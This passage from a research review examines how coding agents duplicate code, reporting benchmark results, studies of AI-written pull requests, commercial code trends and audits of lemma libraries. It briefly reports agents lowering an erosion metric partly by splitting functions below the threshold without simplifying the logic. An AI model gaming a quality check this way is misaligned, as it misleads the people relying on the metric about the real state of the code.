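Agents might reuse more of their own code if they knew more about it. To test this, Ma and colleagues ran Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode with three versions of the task description. The first did not mention earlier tasks. The second, the standard version, gave the name, inputs, return value and behaviour of each earlier function. The third included the full source code of every earlier module. The earlier modules' files were in the repository in all three settings.

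| | No information | List of interfaces | Full source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own functions called | 30.0% | 67.8% | 29.2% |
| Library targets read | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.5% |
| Chains with a reimplementation by the fifth task | 89.3% | 69.3% | 94.7% |
| Tasks with all tests passed | 30.4% | 30.4% | 27.7% |

Giving the model a short list of its existing functions more than doubled its reuse of them, while giving it the full source did not help. When it had the source, it tended to rewrite the logic instead of importing it. The list may make it clearer that the functions are finished and available to call, while the source code may serve as an example to imitate.

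However, as Ma and colleagues point out, only the list came with a note encouraging the agent to reuse its earlier functions. The general instructions in all three settings also told agents to reuse existing modules where sensible, but the note was a second, more specific encouragement. The experiment cannot separate the note's effect from the list's. Adding the same note to the full source, or removing it from the list, would have separated them. The result also comes from one model in one harness.

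The list also had a drawback. With it, the agent opened 13.5 files per task instead of 27.7 and called 50.5% of the library targets instead of 58.9%. The agent seems to have relied on the list and explored less, so it reused more of its own code and less of everyone else's.

Based on the last row of the table, a reward of 1 for passing every test would have averaged 0.304 both with the list and without it, even though self-reuse differed by 38 percentage points. For this model and these tasks, a completion-only reward would hardly have differed between the two ways of working.

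### Programs that agents extend for themselves

SlopCodeBench, the benchmark from Orlanski and colleagues that includes the code-search tool described earlier, starts from an empty directory, whereas RepoReuse starts from well-organised libraries. It has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints in total, with three to eight per problem. At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and has to extend its own program. The specification covers only the program's external behaviour, so the agent chooses the internal design. The agent never sees the tests.

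The benchmark measures two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = (lines flagged by a rule or belonging to a clone) / (all lines of code)

The rules are 137 patterns for wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both flagged and cloned counts once, so a 200-line program with 50 flagged lines and 40 cloned lines, including 10 that are both, has a verbosity of (50 + 40 − 10)/200 = 0.40.

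Erosion measures how much of the program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` adds one more. Every function gets a mass, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

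erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) / (mass of all functions)

For example, a program might have one function of complexity 12 with 36 lines, and four functions of complexity 3 with 9 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √36 = 72 and each small one has a mass of 3 × √9 = 9, so erosion is 72/108, or 0.67.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. Almost all the growth in verbosity came from duplication. Structurally duplicated code grew by 96%, while the density of flagged lines grew by only 0.3%.

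For example, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line `main()` function at the first checkpoint of `forge`, a program that manages computing resources. The function used a standard Python module to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, it had 240 lines, and the model had replaced the module with its own loop. The loop had fourteen nearly identical branches, two for each of seven options, because each option could be typed in two ways. A single helper function could have handled them all. In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski attributes such overgrown functions to a habit of copying and pasting instead of refactoring.

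### Human repositories and later costs

To see whether this is normal for software, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, using up to 30 commits from each. Verbosity averaged 0.44 in the agents' programs and 0.19 in the human repositories, while erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the human repositories. Verbosity grew by 0.0144 per checkpoint in the agents' programs and by 0.0022 per sampled commit in the human repositories. Erosion grew by 0.0264 per checkpoint and 0.0053 per sampled commit.

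The levels are easier to compare than the growth rates, because a checkpoint always adds a substantial feature, while a commit may fix only one line. The gap between sampled commits also varies. The human repositories were older and often much larger than the agents' programs. High verbosity doesn't always indicate neglect. The widely used `transformers` library scores 0.451, above the average for agents, because it keeps separate files for each family of models.

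The evidence that duplication causes trouble later is surprisingly weak. Orlanski and colleagues correlated several measures of the code with the results at the next checkpoint:

| Measure of the code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cloned lines | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

A program with more clones was hardly more likely to fail the next tests and only slightly more expensive to extend. Total size predicted both failure and expense better, though larger programs may simply belong to harder problems. Problems with at most eight checkpoints may also end before duplicates cause much damage. Still, if these correlations held in training, a reward for passing the next task would penalise cloning very little. They also suggest that a parsimony term on clones would need a justification beyond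 the next task's pass rate, such as easier maintenance over many years.

### Scores of newer models

Newer models have since superseded those in the original study. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped fund the benchmark, publishes newer results on its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard. The strict solve rate in the table is the share of checkpoints at which the program passes all tests, including those from earlier checkpoints.

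| Model and reasoning effort | Strict solve rate | Erosion | Verbosity | Cloned lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | 1.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol, extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 | 20.3% |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.2% |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | 3.3% |

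The best strict solve rate has risen only from 29 to 32 of 196 checkpoints. Verbosity has improved much more. GPT-6 Astra's code is now less verbose than the average human repository, although its erosion is still well above the human average. GPT-6 Sol is an exception, with cloned lines making up a fifth of its code at extra-high effort but only 2.5% at medium effort. The breakdown of verbosity may be unreliable, because the leaderboard lists shares of flagged lines that are larger than verbosity, which should be impossible under the definitions.

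Dex Horthy, the founder of a company that sells tools for coding agents, ran a smaller test on six of the problems. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*, the models Fable and Sol each passed 10 of 30 checkpoints strictly, and every model accumulated defects as the problems went on. Horthy does not consider the results conclusive because the sample is so small.

### Prompts for cleaner code

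The simplest remedy is to ask for better code. Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts on three GPT models. One, called anti-slop, lists bad habits to avoid, such as oversized functions and needless checks. The other asks the agent to plan first, write a simple solution and then refactor it. The anti-slop prompt had the larger effect on quality:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict solve rate | Cost per checkpoint |
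|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The prompts made the code start out cleaner, but its quality generally declined at about the same rate. Quality improved from start to finish only for GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt. GPT-5.5 solved noticeably fewer checkpoints with either prompt, so the prompts may have made its code cleaner but less correct.

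Neither prompt tells the agent to look for existing code or to avoid duplicating it. Both list "a ton of helper methods" among the things to minimise, which could discourage an agent from moving shared logic into a helper. The experiment therefore tests general advice about quality, and a direct instruction to reuse code might have worked differently. In RepoReuse, where the prompt did ask for reuse, agents still called fewer of their own functions as the chain went on.

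Feedback during the work has a more lasting effect, at least on erosion. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) measured the code after every change and sent the agent a list of the functions it had just edited that had a complexity above 6. They tested four newer models on 35 SlopCodeBench problems. A control group received equally frequent reminders about code quality but no measurements, and its final erosion was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash, 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. With the measurements, average erosion was at most 0.022 at every checkpoint.

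The reminders alone also lowered erosion by 0.13 to 0.38 compared with no messages. For Claude Haiku 5.5, they accounted for most of the improvement. Repeatedly reminding the model of the problem can therefore prevent a steady rise in erosion without retraining.

Part of the improvement came from splitting functions. In the example above, dividing the function of complexity 12 into two functions below the threshold would cut erosion from 0.67 to zero, even if the program's logic stayed the same. When Chapados and colleagues merged helpers that had only one caller back into their callers, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the models. Some of the simplification was real, since total branching in those models' programs fell by 14% to 21% and verbosity also improved.

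Agents that received feedback on both complexity and test coverage had a hidden-test pass rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. That difference could be due to chance, but a second statistical analysis suggested a small but real drop in correctness.

### Near-duplicate scripts within a single task

Agents also repeat themselves within a single task. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the scripts that agents write to reproduce a bug, inspect a value or test a fix. The scripts came from 1,200 attempts to fix bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real issues from open-source Python projects.

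Hu and colleagues count a script as a near-duplicate if its Jaccard similarity to an earlier script is at least 0.60. This similarity is the number of lines the two scripts share divided by the number of distinct lines across both. They ignore blank lines and comments, and exclude scripts with fewer than five remaining lines. For two ten-line scripts, sharing eight lines is enough (8/12 = 0.67) but sharing seven is not (7/13 = 0.54). They chose the threshold after checking 20 pairs by hand for each agent.

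| Agent | Tasks with a near-duplicate | Near-duplicates per task | Share of task cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 0.43 | 1.0% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 51.3% | 2.54 | 9.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 | 68.0% | 4.29 | 8.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | 57.7% | 3.20 | 7.9% |

The first two rows use the same main model, yet near-duplicates were about six times as frequent in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code has an editing tool, while mini-SWE-agent has to change files through shell commands, which often fail without a clear message. Rewriting the whole script can therefore be easier than correcting two lines. Claude Code also instructs the model to avoid creating unnecessary files and sends some exploration to a smaller model.

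Many of these scripts are hardly worth keeping. Of those that agents ran without saving to a file, 81% to 93% only printed or inspected something. Between 40% and 49% of all near-duplicates came directly after the script they resembled, usually with a small correction. Because most of these scripts are temporary, they waste money during the task but do not necessarily leave duplicates in the repository. A reward that does not depend on token count would not penalise them.

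Hu and colleagues then wrote seven general principles for agents, including one to save scripts and revise them instead of writing similar ones. On 200 new tasks from the same benchmark, near-duplicates fell by 66% for Sonnet 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent and by 55% in Claude Code, but by only 12% for MiniMax-M3 and 0.5% for Qwen-3.5 Plus. Hu and colleagues treat these changes as suggestive because the counts vary widely between runs. Rules that Sonnet 4.6 derived from its own past attempts in mini-SWE-agent cut near-duplicates by 45% on the same tasks, but near-duplicates rose by 79% on tasks from a different benchmark. Those rules probably transferred poorly because they dealt with specific situations, such as how to handle unusual characters in a shell command.

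### Is the reward the cause?

All of these studies measured finished models, and none trained a model with a different reward. Their results fit the argument that completion-only rewards leave duplication unpenalised, but they would look much the same if the models duplicated code for another reason.

Training that favours length may be one reason agents rewrite functions they already have. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from a reward based on people's preferences. That research found that much of the improvement in reward came from longer responses. The review also mentions the length bias in GRPO, which is strongest for incorrect answers. Either effect could make code more verbose, although neither study looked at code quality.

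Agents may also imitate poor code. Horthy argues that they treat existing code as an example to follow, so each poor pattern in a repository makes further poor code more likely. This would explain why quality keeps falling after a good start, and it could happen even in a model whose training never rewarded duplication. The large difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent shows that the tools matter too.

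The strong effect of instructions is evidence that models can reuse code. Even without the list of interfaces, Qwen3.7-plus sometimes called its own functions, so a reward for reuse would have some existing behaviour to reinforce. If each of four attempts at a task had an independent 30% chance of calling a given function, there would be about a 75% chance that some attempts called it and others did not. Group-relative training could then favour the attempts that reused the function, provided they also passed the tests.

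To isolate the reward's effect, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with and without a parsimony term, then compare them on the same chains of tasks with the same tools and prompts. SAGE, a training method for agents that build up a library of skills, does vary the reward, but both these benchmarks and studies of AI-written pull requests can only measure what trained agents produce.

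## Duplication in AI-written pull requests and commercial code

In real software projects, new code usually has to pass human review as well as tests. A developer or an agent proposes changes as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. If reviewers reliably objected to duplicated code, a trainer could learn a parsimony term from their reactions.

### Agents and humans in one repository

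Huang and colleagues compared agents' and humans' pull requests in AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub. They kept 3,858 pull requests to Python repositories with more than 500 stars. Measuring duplication takes a lot of computation, so they measured it only in the 617 pull requests to crewAI, the repository with the most pull requests in the dataset.

They wanted to find Type 4 clones, which do the same job in different code, so comparing text would not work. Instead, a model called CodeSage-Large turned every function into an embedding, a list of numbers that places code with similar meaning close together. A second tool filtered out functions that the request had only moved or renamed. The redundancy score of a request is then the highest similarity between any function it adds, f, and any function already in the repository, g:

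score = max over f and g of cos(v(f), v(g))

Here v(f) is the embedding of f, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If a pull request adds three functions whose closest matches score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, its score is 0.8. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.2867, about 1.87 times the human average of 0.1532. The two groups looked similar at low scores and differed mainly between 0.3 and 0.8.

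The score measures resemblance, with no threshold above which a function counts as a clone. Functions that add and delete a user may have similar embeddings although neither could replace the other. Taking the maximum also raises the score of requests that add many functions. If every new function had a 5% chance of closely resembling an old one, a request with two new functions would have about a 10% chance of containing a match, and one with ten would have about a 40% chance. Huang and colleagues do not report how many functions each group added, or how they scored requests that added none. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from one repository and may partly reflect the kind of work that agents did there.

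### What reviewers react to

Huang and colleagues used a model to sort reviewers' comments into six emotions and a neutral category. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral and expressed more joy and sadness, while comments on humans' pull requests expressed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang and colleagues conclude that reviewers overlook redundancy in code because it looks plausible.

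The data are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it. The comments came from all the repositories, but the redundancy scores came from only one, and the study did not check whether more redundant pull requests received different comments. Another possible explanation is that reviewers see little point in getting angry with a program. The emotion model was also trained on general English, so it may misread technical discussion.

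Still, the result suggests a risk in learning a reward from reviewers. Suppose a trainer fits a model to predict how a reviewer will react to a change, then uses its predictions as the reward. If reviewers react the same way to new functions and recreated ones, the model will give duplication almost no weight, and passing attempts will tie as they do under a completion-only reward. The reward could even favour duplicates if agents' pull requests contain more of them and also get friendlier comments, because duplication would then correlate with friendliness in training data that mix agents' and humans' requests.

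Rewarding an agent when maintainers merge its work would probably not help much either. *What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) tracked 12,343 functions that agents had added in 1,664 merged pull requests. Only 2.6% of the functions were deleted between opening and merge, and about three quarters of the requests were merged without revision. In the revised requests, 9.9% of the functions were deleted. These figures don't show how many of the surviving functions were duplicates, and a low deletion rate could also mean that most of the code was needed.

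An AI judge did worse than the reviewers. Watanabe and colleagues gave GPT-4o the source code of each function and asked whether developers would delete it. It caught about one in 40 of the deleted functions. It predicted that one deleted function would survive because the code was readable and robust. A newer, stronger model would face the same difficulty, because a function's code doesn't show whether the repository already has a similar one. A judge of duplication also needs to see the most similar existing functions.

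Watanabe and colleagues also trained a classifier on simple features such as a function's length and the number of words in its name. It found 82.5% of the deleted functions, but only 4.9% of the functions it flagged had been deleted. A penalty based on those features would apply to about 19 surviving functions for each deleted one.

### Do agents clean up duplicates later?

Duplicates would matter less if agents merged them afterwards. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, studied 14,998 commits by agents to Java projects. A commit is a saved set of changes, and refactoring means restructuring code without changing its behaviour. In 26.1% of the commits, the message announced a refactoring and a detection tool confirmed one. GPT-4.1-mini then assigned each of these commits one main purpose. After setting aside those that were really bug fixes, Horikawa and colleagues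 had 3,461 commits to compare with an earlier study of developers at Microsoft:

| Main purpose | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 52.5% | 11.7% |
| Readability | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| Reuse or repurposing | 4.6% | 12.9% |
| Removing duplication | 1.1% | 13.7% |

By this count, only about 38 of the commits were mainly meant to remove duplication. The true number may be higher, because maintainability was a catch-all category, and a commit that merges two copies "to make the code easier to maintain" could easily have been put there. Maintainability was involved in 8 of the 12 disagreements between the two people who checked a sample of the labels. The human figures also come from different developers, in a different setting and at a different time.

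Horikawa and colleagues measured the results of refactorings as well as their stated purposes. Refactorings that changed both a function's interface and its body shortened the affected classes by a median of about 15 lines. However, the median change in the number of known design problems was zero. OpenAI Codex made 89.3% of the commits in the study, so the findings mostly describe one agent. They may also reflect what developers ask for as much as what the agent would choose to do.

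### Changes in commercial code since 2023

The largest dataset comes from two companies that sell tools to software teams, GitClear and GitKraken. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), they analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 and compared recent code with a pre-AI baseline:

| Measure | Definition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Five or more consecutive meaningful lines that repeat | +81% |
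| Moved code | Existing code that a commit rearranges | −70% |
| Functional connectivity | Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |
| Legacy refactoring | Updates to or removals of code untouched for over 12 months | −74% |

The headline claim that reuse fell by 70% refers to moved code. LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025) explains that moved code is treated as a sign of reuse because developers typically move code to consolidate it into reusable modules. But an agent that calls an existing function moves no code, so this measure misses the simplest kind of reuse. Functional connectivity, which fell by half as much, is closer to reuse as this reference defines it.

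The share of moved code can fall even when developers move as much code as before. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* cites an earlier analysis in which moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10% in 2025. If a team that changes 100 lines, including 25 moves, later makes the same 25 moves but also writes 150 extra lines, the share falls to 10% although the team consolidates just as much code. In the same analysis, copied lines rose from 8% to 18% of changes, which extra volume alone cannot explain.

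The results are also hard to reconcile with one another. For 2024 alone, GitClear had reported an eightfold increase in blocks of five or more lines that duplicate adjacent code. The 81% rise between 2023 and 2026 is much smaller, so the measure, the sample or both must have changed. The new data also begin in 2023, so they lack the baseline that GitClear (2024) used, which was earlier years when AI was much less prevalent.

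None of this isolates the effect of AI. GitClear's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025), which presents earlier results, took its yearly figures for AI adoption from developer surveys, so it could show only that two trends rose together. In the newer data, a quarter of commits are AI-assisted. If the other three quarters had kept their old rate of duplication, and all commits were of similar size, AI-assisted commits would need about 4.2 times the old rate to produce an 81% rise overall (0.75 + 0.25 × 4.24 = 1.81). That is possible, but it is also possible that AI-assisted commits are larger, that some AI use went unrecorded, or that the mix of projects changed.

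Comparing individual developers creates a different problem, because heavy users of AI already differ from other developers. GitClear attributes part of their higher output to these differences. The company also has a stake in the results, since its *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* offers to produce the same data for readers' teams.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) removes much of this uncertainty by using a control group. It studied 806 GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025, dating each adoption by the first Cursor configuration file in the repository. The control group was 1,380 repositories that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main language and similar recent activity.

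The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time among adopters with those in a control group. If duplicated lines rose from 10% to 12% among adopters and from 10% to 11% in the control group, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. The method assumes that both groups would have followed similar trends without Cursor, and their trends before adoption showed no evidence against this assumption.

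| Outcome | Estimated effect of adoption | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Yes |
| Warnings from a code checker | +30.3% | Yes |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |

The extra speed lasted about two months, but the warnings and complexity persisted. The estimated increase in duplication is relative, so a share of 10% would rise to 10.7%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −2% to +17%. Cursor may therefore have increased duplication somewhat, but an 81% increase in this measure would be far outside that interval.

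A small increase in duplication across a whole codebase can reflect a larger increase in new code. If a project of 100,000 lines, 10% of them duplicated, adds 20,000 lines of which 20% are duplicated, its overall share rises only to 11.7%, a relative increase of 17%. The repositories in the study also used Cursor to very different degrees, and He and colleagues mention a possible modest increase among the heaviest adopters. Some control repositories probably used other AI tools, which would shrink the estimated difference.

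The results also depend on the definition of a duplicate. He and colleagues used SonarQube, which usually reports a duplicate only when at least ten consecutive statements or 100 tokens are repeated. It would miss a five-line copy that GitClear counts and nearly all Type 4 clones, so the Cursor result is compatible with the higher redundancy in crewAI.

### Do duplicates cause faults?

In *Do Code Clones Matter?* (first published in 2009), Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2017) looked for faults caused by changing one copy of code and forgetting the others in four commercial systems and one open-source system. They showed the systems' developers more than 700 groups of clones that differed by a few statements, and the developers confirmed 107 faults. In one pair, a check for missing data had been added to only one copy, so the other could crash.

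Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues (2016) summarise these results in *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults*. The differences were unintentional in 28% of the groups, and about half of those were faults. That implies faults in about 14% of the groups, close to the 107 in 700 (15%).

Other studies found less harm. Wagner and colleagues cite work by Rahman, Bird and Devanbu on four open-source projects, where most bugs had no significant association with clones and cloned code had fewer defects than other code. Krinke found that about half of the changes to clones were inconsistent, but that the copies then mostly developed independently, as expected if they served different purposes. Bettenburg and colleagues judged that only 1% to 4% of inconsistent changes introduced a fault. Part of the disagreement comes from the unit each study counts, since a group of clones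 can go through many harmless changes and still contain one fault.

Wagner and colleagues also examined three systems at a German engineering company, using faults that users or developers had reported. About 17% of the Type 3 clones contained such a fault. Developers had changed most of these clones at the same time, and for half of the faults they fixed every copy. Longer clones were only slightly more likely to be faulty. Wagner and colleagues suggest that developers of two of the systems knew about the copies, which may have limited the damage.

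That explanation matters for agents because a person who copies a function knows, at least for a while, that the original exists, whereas an agent may rewrite a function without finding the original. Nobody then knows that the two versions are related, and searching for a line of one will not find the other. Studies of copied code may therefore understate the risk from recreated code. But an agent can search a whole repository before every fix, which few people would do.

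### Do they slow agents down?

There is little direct evidence on this. Polyscan's *Ruff, mypy, pytest, and then what?* (2026), a blog post by the maker of a code analysis tool, describes an agent that had written four similar functions over several sessions. When the developer asked for a change to how the program normalised a value, the agent read all four, changed one, ran the tests, and discovered that other code relied on a different copy. It eventually edited three of the four. Neither the agent nor the developer knew which version was the main one. The example fits the argument against duplication, but it is one anecdote from a company that sells a product to address the problem.

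Broader studies don't single out duplication. CodeScene's *AI Coding Assistants Increase Defect Risk by 30% in Unhealthy Code* (2026), a press release about the company's own peer-reviewed research, reports that the risk of defects is at least 30% higher when assistants work on code that scores poorly on a general measure of quality. He et al. found that projects with more warnings and higher complexity went on to add fewer lines, but did not run this test for duplicated lines. In SlopCodeBench, cloned lines were at most weakly linked to later failures and costs.

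The effects may also take longer to appear. Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) estimates that AI generated only 1.9% of the enterprise code in production, so most commercial teams have not yet maintained much of it for long. For now, the case for penalising duplication rests more on mixed evidence about faults than on any measured loss of speed.

### Duplicates that a penalty should spare

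Some cloning is sound design. Kapser and Godfrey described eleven patterns of cloning in real systems, each with advantages and drawbacks, and argued that developers often clone code for good engineering reasons. For example, a team adding support for a new device may copy an existing driver and change the copy, which avoids the risk of breaking devices that already work.

A useful test is whether the copies would have to change together. Suppose a shop has two functions that read dates from its own invoices. If the invoice format changes, both must change, so one should be removed. Now suppose one function reads dates from supplier A and the other from supplier B, and both suppliers happen to use the same format today. The code may be identical, but a change by supplier A should not affect supplier B's function. Merging the two would create a dependency that someone would later have to undo.

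By this test, a parsimony term should not penalise variants for different platforms or customers if their owners expect them to diverge. It should also allow copies on either side of a boundary that maintainers want to keep, such as two services that different teams release separately. The maintainers of the `transformers` library deliberately keep its model files separate in this way. Old versions of a function should be exempt while callers are still switching to the new one, but the exemption should expire.

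Other duplicates cause too little trouble to be worth removing. Calling a shared function may take as much text as writing out a three-line idiom, and tests often repeat their setup so that a reader can understand each one separately. Code generated from a template needs no penalty either, since a developer can change the template and regenerate every copy. Juergens and colleagues excluded generated code from their search for clones.

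A trainer can apply several of these exemptions automatically, with a minimum length and a list of exempt folders. It is harder to tell from the code whether two functions must change together, even when their similarity score is high. A trainer can check this more directly by setting a later task that changes the underlying rule, such as the invoice format, and seeing whether a correct solution has to edit both functions. This takes a lot of work, but a trainer could do it for a sample of flagged pairs to estimate how often the penalty applies to copies that ought to stay separate.

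## Skill and lemma libraries that grow but are rarely reused

Coding agents usually have to find old functions themselves, but some systems store useful components in a library and show the model the relevant ones for each new task. Two of these systems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, solved more mathematics problems than earlier systems, and their designers attributed much of the improvement to the library. Audits from 2024 and 2025 found that the two systems had hardly reused anything. Both ran on models that are now long out of date, but it is still easy to judge a library by the wrong measure.

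### How LEGO-Prover and TroVE work

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) introduced a system that writes proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Its components are lemmas, which are small proved statements that can serve as steps in larger proofs. The system has two parts that run at the same time:

- The prover takes a problem along with a proof in ordinary English, breaks the proof into steps, and lists lemmas that might help. It retrieves similar lemmas from the library, adds them to the model's prompt, and asks for a complete formal proof. New lemmas that Isabelle accepts go into the library, while the statements of rejected lemmas join a list of requests.
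- The evolver tries to prove the requested lemmas. It also rewrites stored lemmas into more general ones, for example by replacing a fixed number with a variable.

The library grew to 22,532 lemmas, of which the prover wrote only 10.8%. A filter kept out new lemmas whose text closely matched an existing lemma, but it could miss a lemma that restated it in different words, the equivalent of a Type 4 clone.

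*TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) applies a similar idea to Python functions. For each question, the model writes 15 programs. Five use functions from the library, five create a new helper function, and five do neither. TroVE runs them all and picks the most common answer. It breaks ties by choosing the program with the fewest operations, a form of lexicographic parsimony pressure. It also periodically deletes functions used fewer than ½ log₁₀(n) times, where n is the number of questions so far. After 200 questions the threshold is 1.15, so a function used only once is deleted.

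Both systems looked successful. LEGO-Prover solved 57.0% of the validation problems in miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems, compared with 48.0% for the best earlier system. In a shorter test, removing the library lowered LEGO-Prover's score from 50.4% to 47.1%, a difference of about eight problems out of 244. TroVE answered 20% of the questions from MATH, another set of competition problems, compared with 12% for the same model without a library.

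Accuracy was the main evidence in both cases. Wang and colleagues also counted the operations in each solution and the functions in the library, but not how often solutions reused those functions. The LEGO-Prover team checked 135 solved problems and found that 24% used a retrieved lemma, about half of them by copying it directly. However, this figure counts problems that used any lemma, so a library whose lemmas each helped with only one problem could score just as high.

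### One lemma, reused once

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, searched LEGO-Prover's published logs for lemmas that appeared in more than one solution. Of more than 20,000 lemmas, 1,233 (about 6%) were in the prover's prompt during the final, successful attempt at a problem. Only one of these appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. Matching lemmas by name, to allow for small edits, raised the count from one to six.

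These logs cannot show whether the evolver built new lemmas from old ones, or whether old lemmas helped as examples. To test for these indirect benefits, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave every problem its own library, so that nothing could pass between problems. On 12 randomly chosen problems, this version solved one fewer than the original. The stored lemmas that might have made the difference were trivial facts such as a² ≥ 0. The test is weak evidence by itself, because 12 problems are very few and give a shared library less chance to help than the full set would.

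The evidence on TroVE is stronger. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it on 3,201 MATH questions, and its final libraries held 15 functions it had written. Correct solutions reused only two of them, a test for perfect squares (once) and a test for prime numbers (twice). They then removed the option to import functions, while keeping the total at 15 programs per question. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, with statistically significant gains in two, and fell slightly in geometry. In number theory, it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%.

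### Extra attempts explain most of the gains

If the libraries were rarely reused, something else must have raised the scores. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggested that in LEGO-Prover it was self-correction. When Isabelle rejects a lemma, the evolver tries to prove it again, so the system gets more attempts at the steps that failed.

For TroVE, they pointed to repeated sampling combined with the vote. A model that answers a question correctly in one attempt out of five will produce about three correct programs in 15 attempts. If its wrong answers all differ from each other, the correct answer wins the vote.

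Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, confirmed that TroVE's advantage came mainly from sampling more answers. When they gave the model without a library 15 attempts, the same number as TroVE, its accuracy rose from the published 12% to 24%. TroVE reached 25% after they fixed an error in how it chose between answers, and the remaining one-percentage-point difference was not significant.

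LEGO-Prover's advantage also depended on extra computation. In a follow-up study, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, compared it with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system that turns an English proof directly into a formal one. One LEGO-Prover attempt cost 6 to 14 times as much, mainly because the evolver runs alongside the prover. The table shows the share of problems each system solved:

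| Model | Share of test set used | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With the two stronger models, LEGO-Prover beats Draft-Sketch-Prove when both get the same number of attempts, but the advantage disappears at equal cost. The results for these models come from only about 49 and 24 problems. A longer comparison gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts instead of giving LEGO-Prover fewer, and the result was similar.

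### Lemmas that fit only one problem

The follow-up also examined why lemmas went unused. The models could copy a lemma from the prompt, and did so word for word in 19 of 273 successful proofs, but no lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof.

A lemma might still help as a model to imitate. To look for such imitation, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues calculated the share of a lemma's words and symbols that appear in the same order in a finished proof. Lemmas retrieved by the prover resembled at least one proof more closely than other lemmas in the library did, but this difference vanished when the test required resemblance to two different proofs.

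They conclude that LEGO-Prover learns lemmas that are too specific to help in other proofs. This fits how the system creates them, since many start as requests for a step in one particular proof. In the original LEGO-Prover study, 71% of the directly copied lemmas came from such requests. The evolver was supposed to generalise them, but a more general lemma is useful only if another problem needs it.

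Retrieval also limited reuse. For some problems, it never supplied a lemma that it also supplied for another problem, so the prover could not have reused one there even if the library held a suitable lemma.

### When there is little to reuse

Low reuse may be due to the problems rather than the system. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked through the MATH questions and tentatively concluded that they are too varied for shared Python functions to help much. Standard libraries already cover most of what the questions have in common. The LEGO-Prover team similarly noted that many miniF2F problems are easy enough to solve without any stored lemma.

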